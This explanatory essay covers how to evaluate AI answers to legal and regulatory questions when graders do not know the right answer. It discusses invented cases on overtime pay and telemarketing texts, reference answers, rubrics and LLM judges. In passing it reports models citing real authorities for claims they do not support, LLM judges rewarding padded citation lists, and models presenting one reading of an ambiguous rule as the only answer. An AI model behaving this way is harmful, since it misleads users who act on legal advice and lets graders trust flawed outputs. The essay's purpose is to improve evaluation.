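# Evaluating AI answers to legal and regulatory questions when the graders do not know the right answer

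## What it means to grade a legal answer without knowing the right one

Lawyers, companies, courts and members of the public put legal questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and research assistants. To learn how far people can rely on the answers, an evaluator collects a set of questions, runs a system on them and asks someone to grade the results. The grader often has no answer key she can trust, because the law on the point is hard to find, because competent lawyers read it differently, or because no court or agency has dealt with it yet. She lacks the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not any grader knows it.

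### A wrong answer with a good citation

In an invented case, an employer in Ohio asks an AI system on 2 March 2026 for the lowest weekly salary at which it can treat its office manager as exempt from federal overtime pay. Federal law requires time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week, but exempts executive, administrative and professional employees who have the right duties and earn enough. The system replies that the minimum is $1,128 a week, that it rose from $844 on 1 January 2025, and that the manager's duties must also qualify. It cites section 541.600 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules.

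A general practitioner who checks this answer will look up the section, find $1,128 and pass the answer. The printed Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also contains a worked example that uses the higher figure, about an artist who gets $600 for a picture.

The correct minimum is $684. The Department of Labor gave the history in the Federal Register notice *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions for Executive, Administrative, Professional, Outside Sales* (2026). In April 2024 it had published a rule that raised the minimum in two steps, to $844 and then to $1,128. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside on 15 November 2024, so the second increase never took effect, and the Department enforced the older figure of $684. But the rule's text stayed in the Code for another eighteen months, until the Department removed it on 15 May 2026, after the appeals had ended. The Department said it acted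 at once partly because further delay could mislead people who look up their rights in the Code.

An attorney who graded the same answer in June 2026 would have opened the same section in the eCFR, the Code's online edition (*§ 541.600 Amount of salary required*), seen $684 and failed the answer, even though the minimum salary was the same in both months. An employer who trusted the answer and raised the manager's salary from $684 to $1,128 a week would spend an extra $444 a week, or $23,088 a year, to keep an exemption it already had.

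### Obscure, contested and undecided questions

The overtime question is obscure, meaning that legal authority resolves it but the answer is hard to find and the graders may not know it. Whether a question is obscure depends on who is grading. An employment lawyer who followed the Texas litigation would call this one settled, meaning that known authority resolves it and competent lawyers give the same answer. A general practitioner would need to do more research or ask a colleague who knows the field.

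A contested question is one on which courts, agencies or competent lawyers differ, so research will not produce a single answer. For example, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal statute against unwanted telemarketing, lets people sue over certain "telephone calls" to numbers on the national do-not-call list. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a marketing text message is not a telephone call. Fox Rothschild's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA* describes a direct conflict with the Ninth Circuit. Both positions are defensible, meaning that a competent lawyer could support either with proper authority and argument even if others would answer differently. A grader who fails every answer that takes the Ninth Circuit's side is therefore grading by her own preference.

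This kind of disagreement can be hard to spot from a single case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for appeals with a dissenting opinion, on the grounds that a dissent shows competent experts reaching different conclusions. The filter is sensible, but it would miss the text-message question, because the Seventh Circuit panel was unanimous and the disagreement is between courts.

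An undecided question is one that no authority has yet addressed. Suppose a state legislature passed a law last month that requires employers to give "prompt" notice of a shift change, and no court or agency has said how many hours that allows. Lawyers call the first lawsuit on such a question a case of first impression. Jacksonville University's *Legal Research* explains that there is no precedent to follow, and that lawyers borrow from other jurisdictions, whose rulings are persuasive but not binding. The best answer is based on the wording of the statute and any comparable law, and makes clear that the question is open.

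The value of a cautious reply therefore depends on the question. Evaluators use the term "abstention" when a system declines to give a definite answer, or replies that the law is unclear or the authority is missing. The reply "The law on this is unclear" is accurate for the notice statute. It is incomplete for the text message, because a user whose location is known can learn which court's ruling applies there, and it is wrong for the overtime salary. A grader who does not know the law on any of the three cannot tell these cases apart.

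### Which law binds, where and when

Lawyers call the sources that determine a legal answer "authority". *Which Court Is Binding?* (Painter and Mayer, 2017), a handout for law students, divides it into binding authority, which a court must follow, and persuasive authority, which a court may choose to follow. Four kinds of authority often come up in regulatory questions.

| Kind of authority | Who makes it | Whether it binds | Example |
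|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Yes, if constitutional | The Telephone Consumer Protection Act |
| Regulation | An agency, under power from the legislature | Yes, unless a court sets it aside | The $684 salary minimum |
| Court decision | A court deciding a case | Lower courts in the same system must follow it; elsewhere it can only persuade | The Seventh Circuit's ruling on text messages |
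| Agency guidance | An agency, usually without public comment | Generally no | A compliance guide for employers |

Non-lawyers often confuse regulations with guidance, since both come from the same agency and look equally official. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, describe regulations as rules with the force of law that agencies issue under authority delegated by Congress. Guidance tells the public how the agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), lawyers agree that policy statements do not bind anyone, but they agree less about interpretive rules, which are guidance that states how an agency reads a statute or regulation. An answer may therefore quote guidance accurately and still overstate what the law requires.

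Whether a court must follow another court's decision depends on more than geography. A Ninth Circuit ruling binds the federal trial courts in its region, but not federal courts elsewhere or California's state courts, even though California is in the Ninth Circuit. On questions of California law, federal courts must follow the California Supreme Court.

Jurisdiction can reverse an answer. In *Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls"*, Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) told clients that the Seventh Circuit's ruling eliminated a key do-not-call claim over text messages in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Someone who receives the same messages in California can still cite Ninth Circuit rulings to support the claim. State law can also change the answer. The $684 overtime threshold is federal, and in *Federal Court Vacates DOL's 2024 Overtime Rule*, Damm and Swafford-Harris warned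 employers to check the rules separately in many states, including California and New York.

The right answer can also depend on the date. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that administers the telemarketing statute, interpreted "telephone call" to include text messages, and until recently federal courts had to apply that interpretation, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) recount. On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts in enforcement proceedings may decide for themselves whether an agency has read a statute correctly (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations*, 2025). Whether a text message counts as a telephone call became a contested question in federal trial courts, even though the wording of the statute had not changed.

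Even good explanations of the law become outdated. The Congressional Research Service's 2021 paper on guidance describes Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That description was correct in April 2021, but the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine on 28 June 2024, as the same office explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). If a system learned the old doctrine from such a paper and a grader checked the system's answer against the same paper, the grader would miss the error.

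### The parts of an evaluation

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has all the usual parts of an evaluation. The systems under test were thirteen language models, each able to search the web and a database of court opinions. The question set held 413 open-ended questions on US law. For each question, a practicing attorney wrote a reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct (many papers call it the gold answer), and a rubric, a list of criteria the grader uses to score a response. The reference answers averaged 536 words and the rubrics about nine yes-or-no items. A rubric for the overtime question might require that the response give $684, mention that a court vacated the 2024 rule, and point out that the manager's duties also matter.

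A grader is the person or machine that scores a response. In *Legal Research Bench*, three attorneys graded a sample of the responses, and GPT-5.4 graded all of them as an LLM judge, meaning a language model used as a grader. The final score depends heavily on the rule for combining the results on individual criteria. Drozdov and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it met every criterion and its citations checked out. Under that rule, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 percent of the questions correctly, although the same responses earned 85.4 percent of the available rubric points.

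All of this depends on the reference answer being correct. Had the attorney who wrote the overtime item copied $1,128 from the Code, a careful judge would have failed every correct response. Drozdov and colleagues guarded against such errors by having a second attorney review each item and by fixing an "as of" date wherever the law might change. Each item took about four attorney-hours, or some 1,650 hours for the whole set. They also included only questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which helps keep the reference answers reliable but excludes questions on which competent attorneys would disagree.

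### Graders who agree and are all wrong

Suppose ten AI systems answer the overtime question in March 2026. Six answer $1,128 and four answer $684, which is correct. Three attorneys, working separately, check each answer against the Code, pass the six and fail the four. All thirty of their grades are wrong, even though the attorneys agree with each other in all thirty pairwise comparisons (three pairs of attorneys on each of ten answers).

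Measurement specialists keep two properties apart that this example splits completely. Reliability is how far grades stay the same when the grader, the run or the occasion changes. Validity is how far grades measure what they are meant to measure, which here is the legal quality of the answer. The three attorneys are perfectly reliable as a group and their grades have no validity at all. (A second round of grading in June would have upset the reliability too.)

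All three attorneys relied on the same page, so their mistakes were not independent. If each had gone wrong in her own way, the grades would have scattered and the evaluator would have noticed. Instead, the agreement figures showed no sign of the error, and a fourth attorney with the same habits would only have made the result look more reliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal writing, therefore treats agreement with human graders as evidence of reliability and validity, but not proof of either. Statistics that correct for chance agreement do not solve this problem, because the attorneys did not agree by chance.

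Shared sources are one cause of shared error, and style is another. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that graders may agree because they all respond to surface features only loosely connected with quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp and colleagues (2025) had language models sit the Polish exam for members of the National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee found the style and language of the models' draft judgments exceptionally good but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. The committee knew those provisions, but graders who did not would have had to judge the drafts mostly on their prose.

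### What depends on the grades

People act on legal answers, and some of those answers end up in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations. It has 2,203 entries, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. In 933 of the matters, about 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support, an error that checking whether the authority exists would not catch.

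Lawyers can look up the law to check an answer, but members of the public often lack the expertise to verify legal advice, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. They list outdated law and the wrong jurisdiction among the risks. A wrong answer can be expensive. The telemarketing statute allows up to $500 per violation, so a shop that relies on a wrong answer and sends 10,000 texts could owe $5 million.

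Grades also shape future systems, because developers train models to produce more of what scores well. In fields without a mechanical check, the training signal comes mainly from rubric scores and graders' preferences between answers, as Yang and colleagues describe. Passing the $1,128 answer therefore pushes the model towards similar answers, and giving no credit for an honest "I could not find authority" pushes it towards guessing.

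Graders who don't know the right answer have an easier task in mathematics and programming. When a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can accept or reject every step, even if none of the graders could have found the proof. A programmer can run code against tests. Tests can be incomplete, and a formal statement may fail to capture what its author meant, but neither check depends on how convincing the work sounds. Law has no such program, and court rulings are a poor substitute because a strong brief can lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law plainly favors its side.

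### One hundred questions and two systems

Suppose a retail company with shops in several states wants to choose an AI system for its compliance staff. It collects 100 regulatory questions that its managers have asked about wages, telemarketing, product labels and customer data, and attaches a place and a date to each. Three attorneys in general practice will grade the answers separately, without knowing which system wrote each one. None of them specializes in all four fields.

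Two systems are available. System A gives a definite conclusion with citations for all 100 questions. System B usually does the same but sometimes abstains, replying that the law is unclear or that it could not find authority. Nobody has written reference answers or determined how many of the questions have a right answer. The list includes the Ohio overtime question, the shift-notice question, and two versions of the text-message question, one for a customer in Chicago and one for a customer in Los Angeles.

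## Sorting questions by whether a right answer exists

The evaluator should label each of the retail company's 100 questions settled, obscure, contested or undecided before she sees any answers. If she has just read a confident reply with three citations, she may label the question settled because of the reply.

### What to record for each question

The record starts with place, date and facts. Place means the court or agency that would apply the law, which can be narrower than the user's location. For the customer in Los Angeles, the labeler has to note whether the claim would go to federal or state court. The date determines which version of the law applies.

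Even when the law is clear, a question may be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary facts. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the example of a driver who asks what penalty she faces for speeding on a Singapore expressway. The penalty depends on her type of vehicle, her speed and the demerit points she already has. No court disagrees about any of this, so the labeler should label the law settled and record the missing facts in a separate entry.

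She then looks for authority that was in force on the recorded date and for anything that contradicts it, and picks one of four labels.

| Label | Evidence for it | What a good answer does | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Binding authority that practitioners know, and nothing against it | States the rule and applies it | It gives another rule, or calls the law unclear |
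| Obscure | Authority that an ordinary search misses | Finds the authority and confirms that it is still in force | It relies on superseded law, or reports that no authority exists |
| Contested | Courts, agencies or competent lawyers on both sides | Sets out the competing views and says which one governs the user, if any does | It presents one view as the only one |
| Undecided | A documented search that finds nothing on point | Says that nothing decides the question, then reasons from the text and comparable law | It invents a rule, or cites a case that does not reach the point |

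The labeler can make the same mistakes as the graders. A generalist could easily have labeled the Ohio overtime question as settled, with $1,128 as the answer. It helps to have her write down the authority she relied on and record a separate check that no court or agency has since displaced it. If she can't complete that check, she should leave the label blank and send the question to a specialist.

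A contested question can still have a right answer within one jurisdiction. For the text message in Chicago, a good answer gives the Seventh Circuit's rule and, if the company has shops in several states, mentions that the Ninth Circuit disagrees.

Suppose the labeler classifies 50 questions as settled, 22 as obscure, 16 as contested and 12 as undecided. A single reference answer suits the 72 settled and obscure questions, but marking the other 28 against a single answer adds noise to the comparison. If two equally good systems each pick one of two sides at random on those 28 questions, each gains about 14 points by luck, and about one time in twelve the luck alone puts them seven or more points apart.

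### Conflicting rulings, silence and dissents

Two appellate rulings that answer the same question differently are the best evidence that the question is contested. The labeler has to check that both rulings remain good law and that they interpret the same words on similar facts. Courts that agree about the law often reach different results because the facts differ.

Showing that the law is silent is harder, because the labeler must establish that no rule covers the question. She should record the databases she searched, the search terms and the date. A regulation that never mentions a practice may still cover it through general wording, or a background rule may apply. If nothing prohibits a practice and no one needs permission for it, the practice is lawful and the question is settled. The shift-notice statute is different because it imposes a duty and leaves only its extent open.

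Dissenting opinions are an attractive way to identify hard cases because an evaluator can find them quickly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Suttle and Lillis, measures how far opposing arguments sway a model, using five split appellate decisions from each of three jurisdictions. The American cases were drawn at random from an existing collection, and the others were the most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and of the Irish Supreme Court. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument. All 15 cases had a dissent, so the study cannot compare them with unanimous cases, which might have been just as hard.

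A dissent also shows only that a question was hard when the court decided it. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a man who offered to trade his gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm in relation to a drug offense. The same facts now have a binding answer, so a labeler who relied on the dissent would wrongly mark the question as contested. An evaluator can remove the outcome and date the question before the ruling, but a model may still reproduce it from its training data.

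Judges may also disagree about how to interpret a statute, even when they agree about how clear its words are. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, argues that a judge who follows a statute's wording learns little from the vote of a judge who follows its purpose. In a comment quoted in Litigation and Trial's *univ of chicago professors and judges debate ambiguity about ambiguity* (2010), Judge Frank Easterbrook described a split over method in a case about LSD on blotter paper. The drug alone weighed 50 milligrams, far below the one-gram threshold for a five-year minimum sentence, but with the paper it weighed five grams. He wrote that every judge who heard the case on appeal thought the statute ambiguous, but they disagreed about how to respond to the ambiguity. For an evaluator, the question was still contested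 at the time because competent judges gave different answers, but a good answer would have had to explain that the result depended on the method.

Searching opinions for the word "ambiguous" is not a good substitute. Garner observes in *Ambiguity in Law* that judges define the term carefully but are remarkably reluctant to apply it to the text in front of them.

An evaluator can test the dissent method before relying on it by drawing 30 decisions with a dissent and 30 without, removing the outcomes, and asking five lawyers to decide each case. Suppose the lawyers disagree on 21 of the 30 split cases and 9 of the 30 unanimous ones. A dissent then points to a question that divides lawyers 70 percent of the time. But if only 5 percent of appeals produce a dissent, 1,000 appeals would include 50 split cases, 35 of which divide lawyers, and 950 unanimous ones, 285 of which also divide lawyers.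 Looking for dissents would therefore find 35 of the 320 hard questions, or 11 percent. On these invented figures, dissents are a decent way to collect some hard questions, but a unanimous decision is weak evidence that a question was easy.

### Asking lawyers whether the law is clear

Polling experts seems more direct, but the results depend on how the question is worded. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students for *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), using problems such as the LSD case. According to the abstract, which Litigation and Trial reprints, students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers when the researchers asked whether a statute was "ambiguous" as applied to the facts, or whether two readings were both plausible. The bias disappeared when they asked whether other readers would agree about the meaning.

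Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) explain in their follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, that students with strong preferences were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous. An expert labeler who cares about the outcome may therefore report that a contested question is settled in her favor.

The follow-up tested what more than 1,500 students, most in their first semester, thought the statutes meant. Each student read facts from real Supreme Court cases and said which side should win as a matter of policy. The students then had to put that preference aside and interpret the text. Some said which reading they thought better fitted its ordinary meaning, some which reading the drafters intended, and others which reading ordinary readers of English would choose.

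In a case about whether a seller of pornography had to know that a performer was a minor, 85 percent of students who strongly wanted the government to win said the government's reading fitted the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11 percent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures were 37 and 40 percent. Across all the cases, Farnsworth and colleagues measured preferences and readings on four-point scales. Each step in preference moved a student's reading by about 0.53 points when the question was about ordinary meaning and 0.21 when it was about ordinary readers.

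Asking students to predict a court's decision did not help, because their predictions also followed their preferences. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people assume judges and legislators share their own good sense, but do not assume this of ordinary readers. If so, asking an expert what "competent lawyers" would say could fail in the same way, since she presumably considers herself one.

The students also had little legal training or context. Easterbrook objected that the LSD problem left out a neighboring provision, which sets separate thresholds for pure and diluted PCP and had helped the judges interpret the LSD clause. William Eskridge, a legal scholar, thought asking which reading was "better" invited students to give their policy views. Practicing lawyers may do better. In a later experiment with statutory problems, cultural values influenced the answers of law students and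 the public but not those of judges or 217 lawyers.

A safer method is to ask several lawyers separately for their own answers and count how many give each one. Three lawyers are too few, because if 80 percent of the lawyers in a field would give one answer and 20 percent another, three chosen at random will all agree 52 percent of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Ten will all agree about 11 percent of the time.

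Lawyers may disagree because a question is contested or because only some of them have found the controlling case, so counting disagreements alone does not separate contested questions from obscure ones. The evaluator can circulate every authority that anyone cited and ask again. If the answers converge, the question was probably obscure. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar workflow that Chen and Zhang (2023) built for group judgments. Adding context reduced individuals' uncertainty, and deliberation reduced disagreement between people with different perspectives. Using one remedy for both problems tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

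### Measuring ambiguity in the wording

Dong and colleagues propose a measure of their own, called DELTA, which could help a labeler decide where to look harder. It treats a rule as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about what the rule allows in particular cases. Each rater answers two questions about each case, whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who says it permits and does not prohibit scores 1, one who says the opposite scores 0, and one who says it does neither scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average score for a case, the disagreement on that case is

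d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

which runs from 0, when everyone is sure and agrees, to 1, when the average verdict is an even split. The DELTA score of the rule is the average of d over all the cases.

Four raters might judge whether the "prompt notice" statute permits an employer to give 24 hours' notice. Two say it does (scored 1 each), one says it prohibits this (0), and one says it does neither (0.5), so x̄ is 0.625 and d is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.94. Dong and colleagues split d into the part from individual raters' indecision, here 0.25, and the part from differences between raters, here 0.69. The split is useful for labeling. If every rater said that the statute neither permits nor prohibits the conduct, d would be 1 and all of it would come from indecision, a hint that the rule is silent. Disagreement among raters who were each sure would point to a contested reading instead.

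The score depends heavily on which cases the raters judge. If we add an employer who gives a month's notice and one who gives ten minutes', and all four raters agree on both, the statute's score falls from 0.94 to 0.31 even though its wording is the same. Dong and colleagues therefore treat scores as comparable only between rules that the same raters judged on the same cases.

The researchers tested the measure on 20 university speech policies they had written, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to a close copy of a legal test for incitement. They used 20 real campus controversies as cases. For each policy, 30 American adults, evenly divided among Republicans, Democrats and independents, gave their verdicts. The researchers then had language models invent cases and stakeholders and answer as those stakeholders. In this one field, the models' ranking of the policies correlated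 moderately with the human ranking, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relationship.

Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly did worse. Dong and colleagues also built a set of 20 policies in which decisive wording hid disagreement and vague wording hid consensus. The direct ratings ranked these policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order. Because the set was designed to expose this weakness, the result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. They do not claim that their own measure would work well on a set designed to make it fail.

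None of this measures the state of the law. The $1,128 regulation would score close to zero because its wording is clear, even though it is obsolete. Ordinary readers might still disagree about the word "uses" in the gun statute, although the Supreme Court has decided how it applies to a trade. A high score is a reason to search for rulings and conflicts, and the label should depend on what the search finds.

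### Whether a hard question has a right answer

A contested or undecided question may still have one correct answer. Suttle and Lillis write in one place that hard questions have no ground truth, and in another that they have no uncontroversial ground truth. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin spent decades on the difference between these two claims.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it leaves open whether roller skates or a toy electric car count as vehicles. Hart calls this feature of general language "open texture". People who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts. They did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided how to weigh quiet in the park against children's enjoyment. A judge who has to rule on the toy car must make that choice. Hart calls this discretion,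 and says that the judge is making new law to a limited extent. He thought such cases were a minority, since a legal system could not work unless its rules settled the great majority of cases.

Dworkin thought this description left out much of what judges treat as law. His best-known example, in "The Model of Rules" (1967), is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills, read literally, entitled him to it, but the court refused on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law and bind judges even when no rule settles the case. In "Hard Cases" (1975), he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who works out the set of principles that best justifies all the statutes and precedents and decides each new case by it.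 On Dworkin's view, one party normally has a right to win even without a rule that decides the case.

Dworkin wrote that reasonable judges will disagree about which party that is, and that a legal proposition can be true even if nobody can demonstrate it to everyone's satisfaction. He allowed for ties but expected them to be rare in a developed legal system. In a postscript published posthumously in 1994, Hart conceded that he had said too little about principles. But he maintained that principles can also conflict or fail to settle a case, and that the judge must then choose for reasons she can defend but the law does not dictate.

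Hart and Dworkin would judge the answer "The statute requires 24 hours' notice" by different tests. For Hart, it misstates the law because nothing has yet fixed a number, and "48 hours" would be wrong for the same reason. For Dworkin, whether it is right depends on whether the best justification of the statute and the law around it supports that period, and a grader may fail it if she can show that the justification favors another. Hart would accept the reply "Nothing decides this yet" as a correct account of the law. Dworkin would accept that it accurately reports a lack of authority, but not that it answers the legal question of what the statute, properly understood, requires.

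An evaluator can mark most answers without deciding whether Hart or Dworkin is right. On either view, she can fail an answer that invents authority, ignores a binding ruling or claims that a court has decided the point when none has. She can also fail the claim that ten minutes is "prompt" notice of a change to tomorrow's shift if no serious argument supports it. Neither view gives her a reason to fail a well-supported conclusion just because she would have reached another. Hart would deny that her conclusion is the only legally correct one, and Dworkin would ask her to defend it with a better argument, which a mark alone does not provide.

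### Missing facts and hidden choices of meaning

The labels and the record of missing facts are useful only if the evaluation checks whether a system notices for itself what they record. SG-LegalClarify, which Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in November 2026, tests on a large scale whether systems notice missing facts. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on Singapore law and left one or more necessary facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, which makes 1,860 scenarios. The models could question a simulated user before answering, and a panel of three language models graded the responses against 12,546 criteria written by experts.

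Sehwag reports that the 19 models, working without web search, asked no clarifying question in about 39 percent of the scenarios with missing facts. They asked unnecessary questions in about 28 percent of the complete scenarios. Each model therefore missed roughly 296 gaps and asked needless questions in roughly 308 scenarios on average, so it was wrong about whether to ask in almost a third of all scenarios. This is only somewhat better than a model that never asked anything, which would have been wrong in 41 percent.

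Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion in 55.6 percent of trials, a wrong one in 32.1 percent, and no conclusion in the rest. An evaluator who gave full credit for asking good questions would therefore pass many wrong answers.

Such tests are easy to spoil by hinting at the gap. *GRACE* (2026), an evaluation on Canadian law, includes scenarios that omit a fact the statute needs, and its instructions forbid any sign in the question that something is missing. A question can say "Determine whether the Minister's direction is valid" but cannot ask which critical fact is missing. Noticing a gap and asking a useful question may also be separate abilities, so they deserve separate marks. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of consultations on Chinese civil law, the model LegalOne-8B was relatively strong at detecting omissions but weaker than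 most general-purpose models at asking for the missing details.

Even when a question states all the relevant facts, its answer can depend on a word with several legitimate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) argues that language models tend to choose one meaning and present the result as the answer, which it calls ambiguity collapse. The user never learns of the other readings, and a borderline case is labeled as if it were clear-cut. The choice of meaning may also rest on a value judgment that the answer presents as neutral.

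Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions choose between meanings all the time, but they give three reasons to worry more about models. A few systems answer enormous numbers of people, so any tendency repeats at scale. Users are more inclined to treat a polished reply as final than as one opinion to consider. A court's interpretation comes with reasons, an identifiable author and a route of appeal, which a chatbot's usually lacks. They make a conceptual argument with illustrations and do not measure how often models do this. They also accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful at all.

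This suggests that graders should penalize an answer for giving a single reading only when another defensible reading would change what the user should do. An employer who plans to give 24 hours' notice of a shift change needs to know the possible meanings of "prompt", but one who plans to give a month's notice does not. The evaluator should also be careful about having a language model assign the labels. If the model considers only one meaning of "prompt" and labels the question settled, System B will lose marks for hedging when it accurately replies that no court has decided the point.

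## Building a reference answer and knowing its limits

A single reference answer is enough for 72 of the retail company's 100 questions. The evaluator can pay attorneys to write these answers or use existing ones, such as exam solutions, regulators' replies and court rulings. Existing answers cost much less, but they were written for other purposes, and some are of little use for judging whether a legal answer is good.

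### Answers written by attorneys

An attorney can write a reference answer to the exact question, with its date, place and facts, and cite authority for each step. Drozdov and colleagues needed four attorney-hours per item for *Legal Research Bench*. At that rate, 72 answers would take 288 hours. Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour for those from partner firms and $125 for those who came through a data company, so the 288 hours would cost between $36,000 and $288,000.

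A reference answer gives the evaluator the considered view of one or two lawyers, who can be wrong. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 test of four AI products on US legal research, law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Vals AI, the evaluation company that also produced *Legal Research Bench*, let graders depart from a reference answer that had minor errors or gaps. A correct response that conflicts with a flawed reference answer can still be marked wrong unless the grader knows enough law to spot the flaw.

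Mistakes also got into the questions. After collecting the responses, Vals AI found that two questions named the wrong jurisdiction. It reran one and dropped the other, although three of the four products and the lawyers tested for comparison had noticed the mistake and applied the right law.

Those lawyers scored 69 percent overall, compared with 74 to 78 percent for the products. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers may have left out elements that the firms had listed. A short response can therefore lose marks when the reference answer is long, even if it tells the client everything she needs.

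Having a language model write the answers is far cheaper. For *RegGuard* (2026), a compliance assistant for pharmaceutical companies, GPT-4 wrote about 967 question-and-answer pairs from some 139 regulatory documents, and two compliance officers checked a random 15 percent. Checking a sample gives an estimate of the error rate but doesn't correct the errors in the remaining pairs. If the officers had found 7 wrong answers among 145, the other 822 pairs would probably contain about 40 more. The officers rated the questions only 2.89 out of 5 for relevance to real compliance work.

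Some evaluators use the governing rule as the reference. ObliQA, a question set described in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), pairs each question with the provisions that answer it, taken from the rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. A grader can then see whether a system found the right rule, but must still judge whether it applied the rule correctly.

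The list of rules must also be complete. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) reports an audit of 60 questions from its benchmark, whose largest group of questions concerns how institutions may spend research money. Thirteen of the 60 came word for word from an official FAQ, and the annotators did not know which. Annotators usually judged the listed rules sufficient, and they never agreed that a question's list was missing a rule.

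### Official exam solutions

Exam solutions cost almost nothing, and examiners have usually checked them carefully. They show what a profession expects a candidate to know on the day of the exam, so they can go out of date. A solution from October 2024 that gave the overtime minimum as $844 would have been right at the time but wrong by the end of November, because the Texas court had set the rule aside.

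Exam questions also state the relevant facts neatly, which clients rarely do. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) notes that professional exams do not always represent how people use language models. Published solutions may also be in a model's training data, so a good score can come from memorization. Hu and colleagues add that a model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a multiple-choice key will not reveal.

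### Replies from a regulator

Many regulators publish their answers to questions from the public, so an evaluator can get real questions with official answers for free. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, runs one of the larger collections. Supervisors give weight to its answers and check whether banks follow them, but the EBA's *Single Rulebook Q&A* states that they are not legally binding. Unless otherwise stated, each answer refers to the version of the legislation that applied on the day the answer was published.

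A reply therefore represents the supervisor's reading of a rule on a given day. That may be the right reference for a bank that wants to avoid trouble with its supervisor. But a court could read the rule differently, so a grader should not automatically fail a well-argued answer that departs from the reply. The collection may also have nothing for a company with an unusual or urgent problem, because the EBA gives priority to questions that matter to many parties and aims to answer within nine months.

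*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on 2,138 such questions, 1,868 from the EBA and 270 from the EU's securities regulator. Three LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the official replies. On the EBA questions, the better model averaged 4.57 for staying on topic and 2.40 for accuracy. A grader without the official replies would have seen relevant, coherent answers and little sign that so many were wrong.

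The judges had the official replies, but they still gave the highest score to the model whose citations matched those replies least well. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained a smaller model in four ways and tested each version on 100 new questions. The version that the judges scored highest cited 5.11 sources per answer, compared with 1.59 to 1.93 for the others. On a measure that penalizes both extra and missing citations, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.181, below the untrained model's 0.245. The judges apparently mistook a long list of citations for evidence of support.

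Rakhmasari and colleagues describe most of the extra citations as unsupported. The matching score alone cannot establish that, because it also counts a valid provision as an error if the regulator did not cite it.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, SearchFireSafety, built from 876 replies by South Korea's National Fire Agency. The agency's officers cite statutes in their replies as plain text, without links. The researchers extracted these citations and used a search program to propose matching provisions. Each researcher then checked every match independently.

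In one question, the owner of a building with an open-air corridor asks whether the corridor counts towards the floor area when deciding if a floor is "windowless". That status triggers requirements for equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test for a windowless floor but leaves the definition of floor area to a decree under the Building Act, which measures it from the centerlines of the walls. A system that finds only the fire-safety decree will miss the definition that decides the answer. Such links are hard to follow, and the best search method that Chae and colleagues tried found, on average, 54.7 percent of the relevant provisions in its first ten results.

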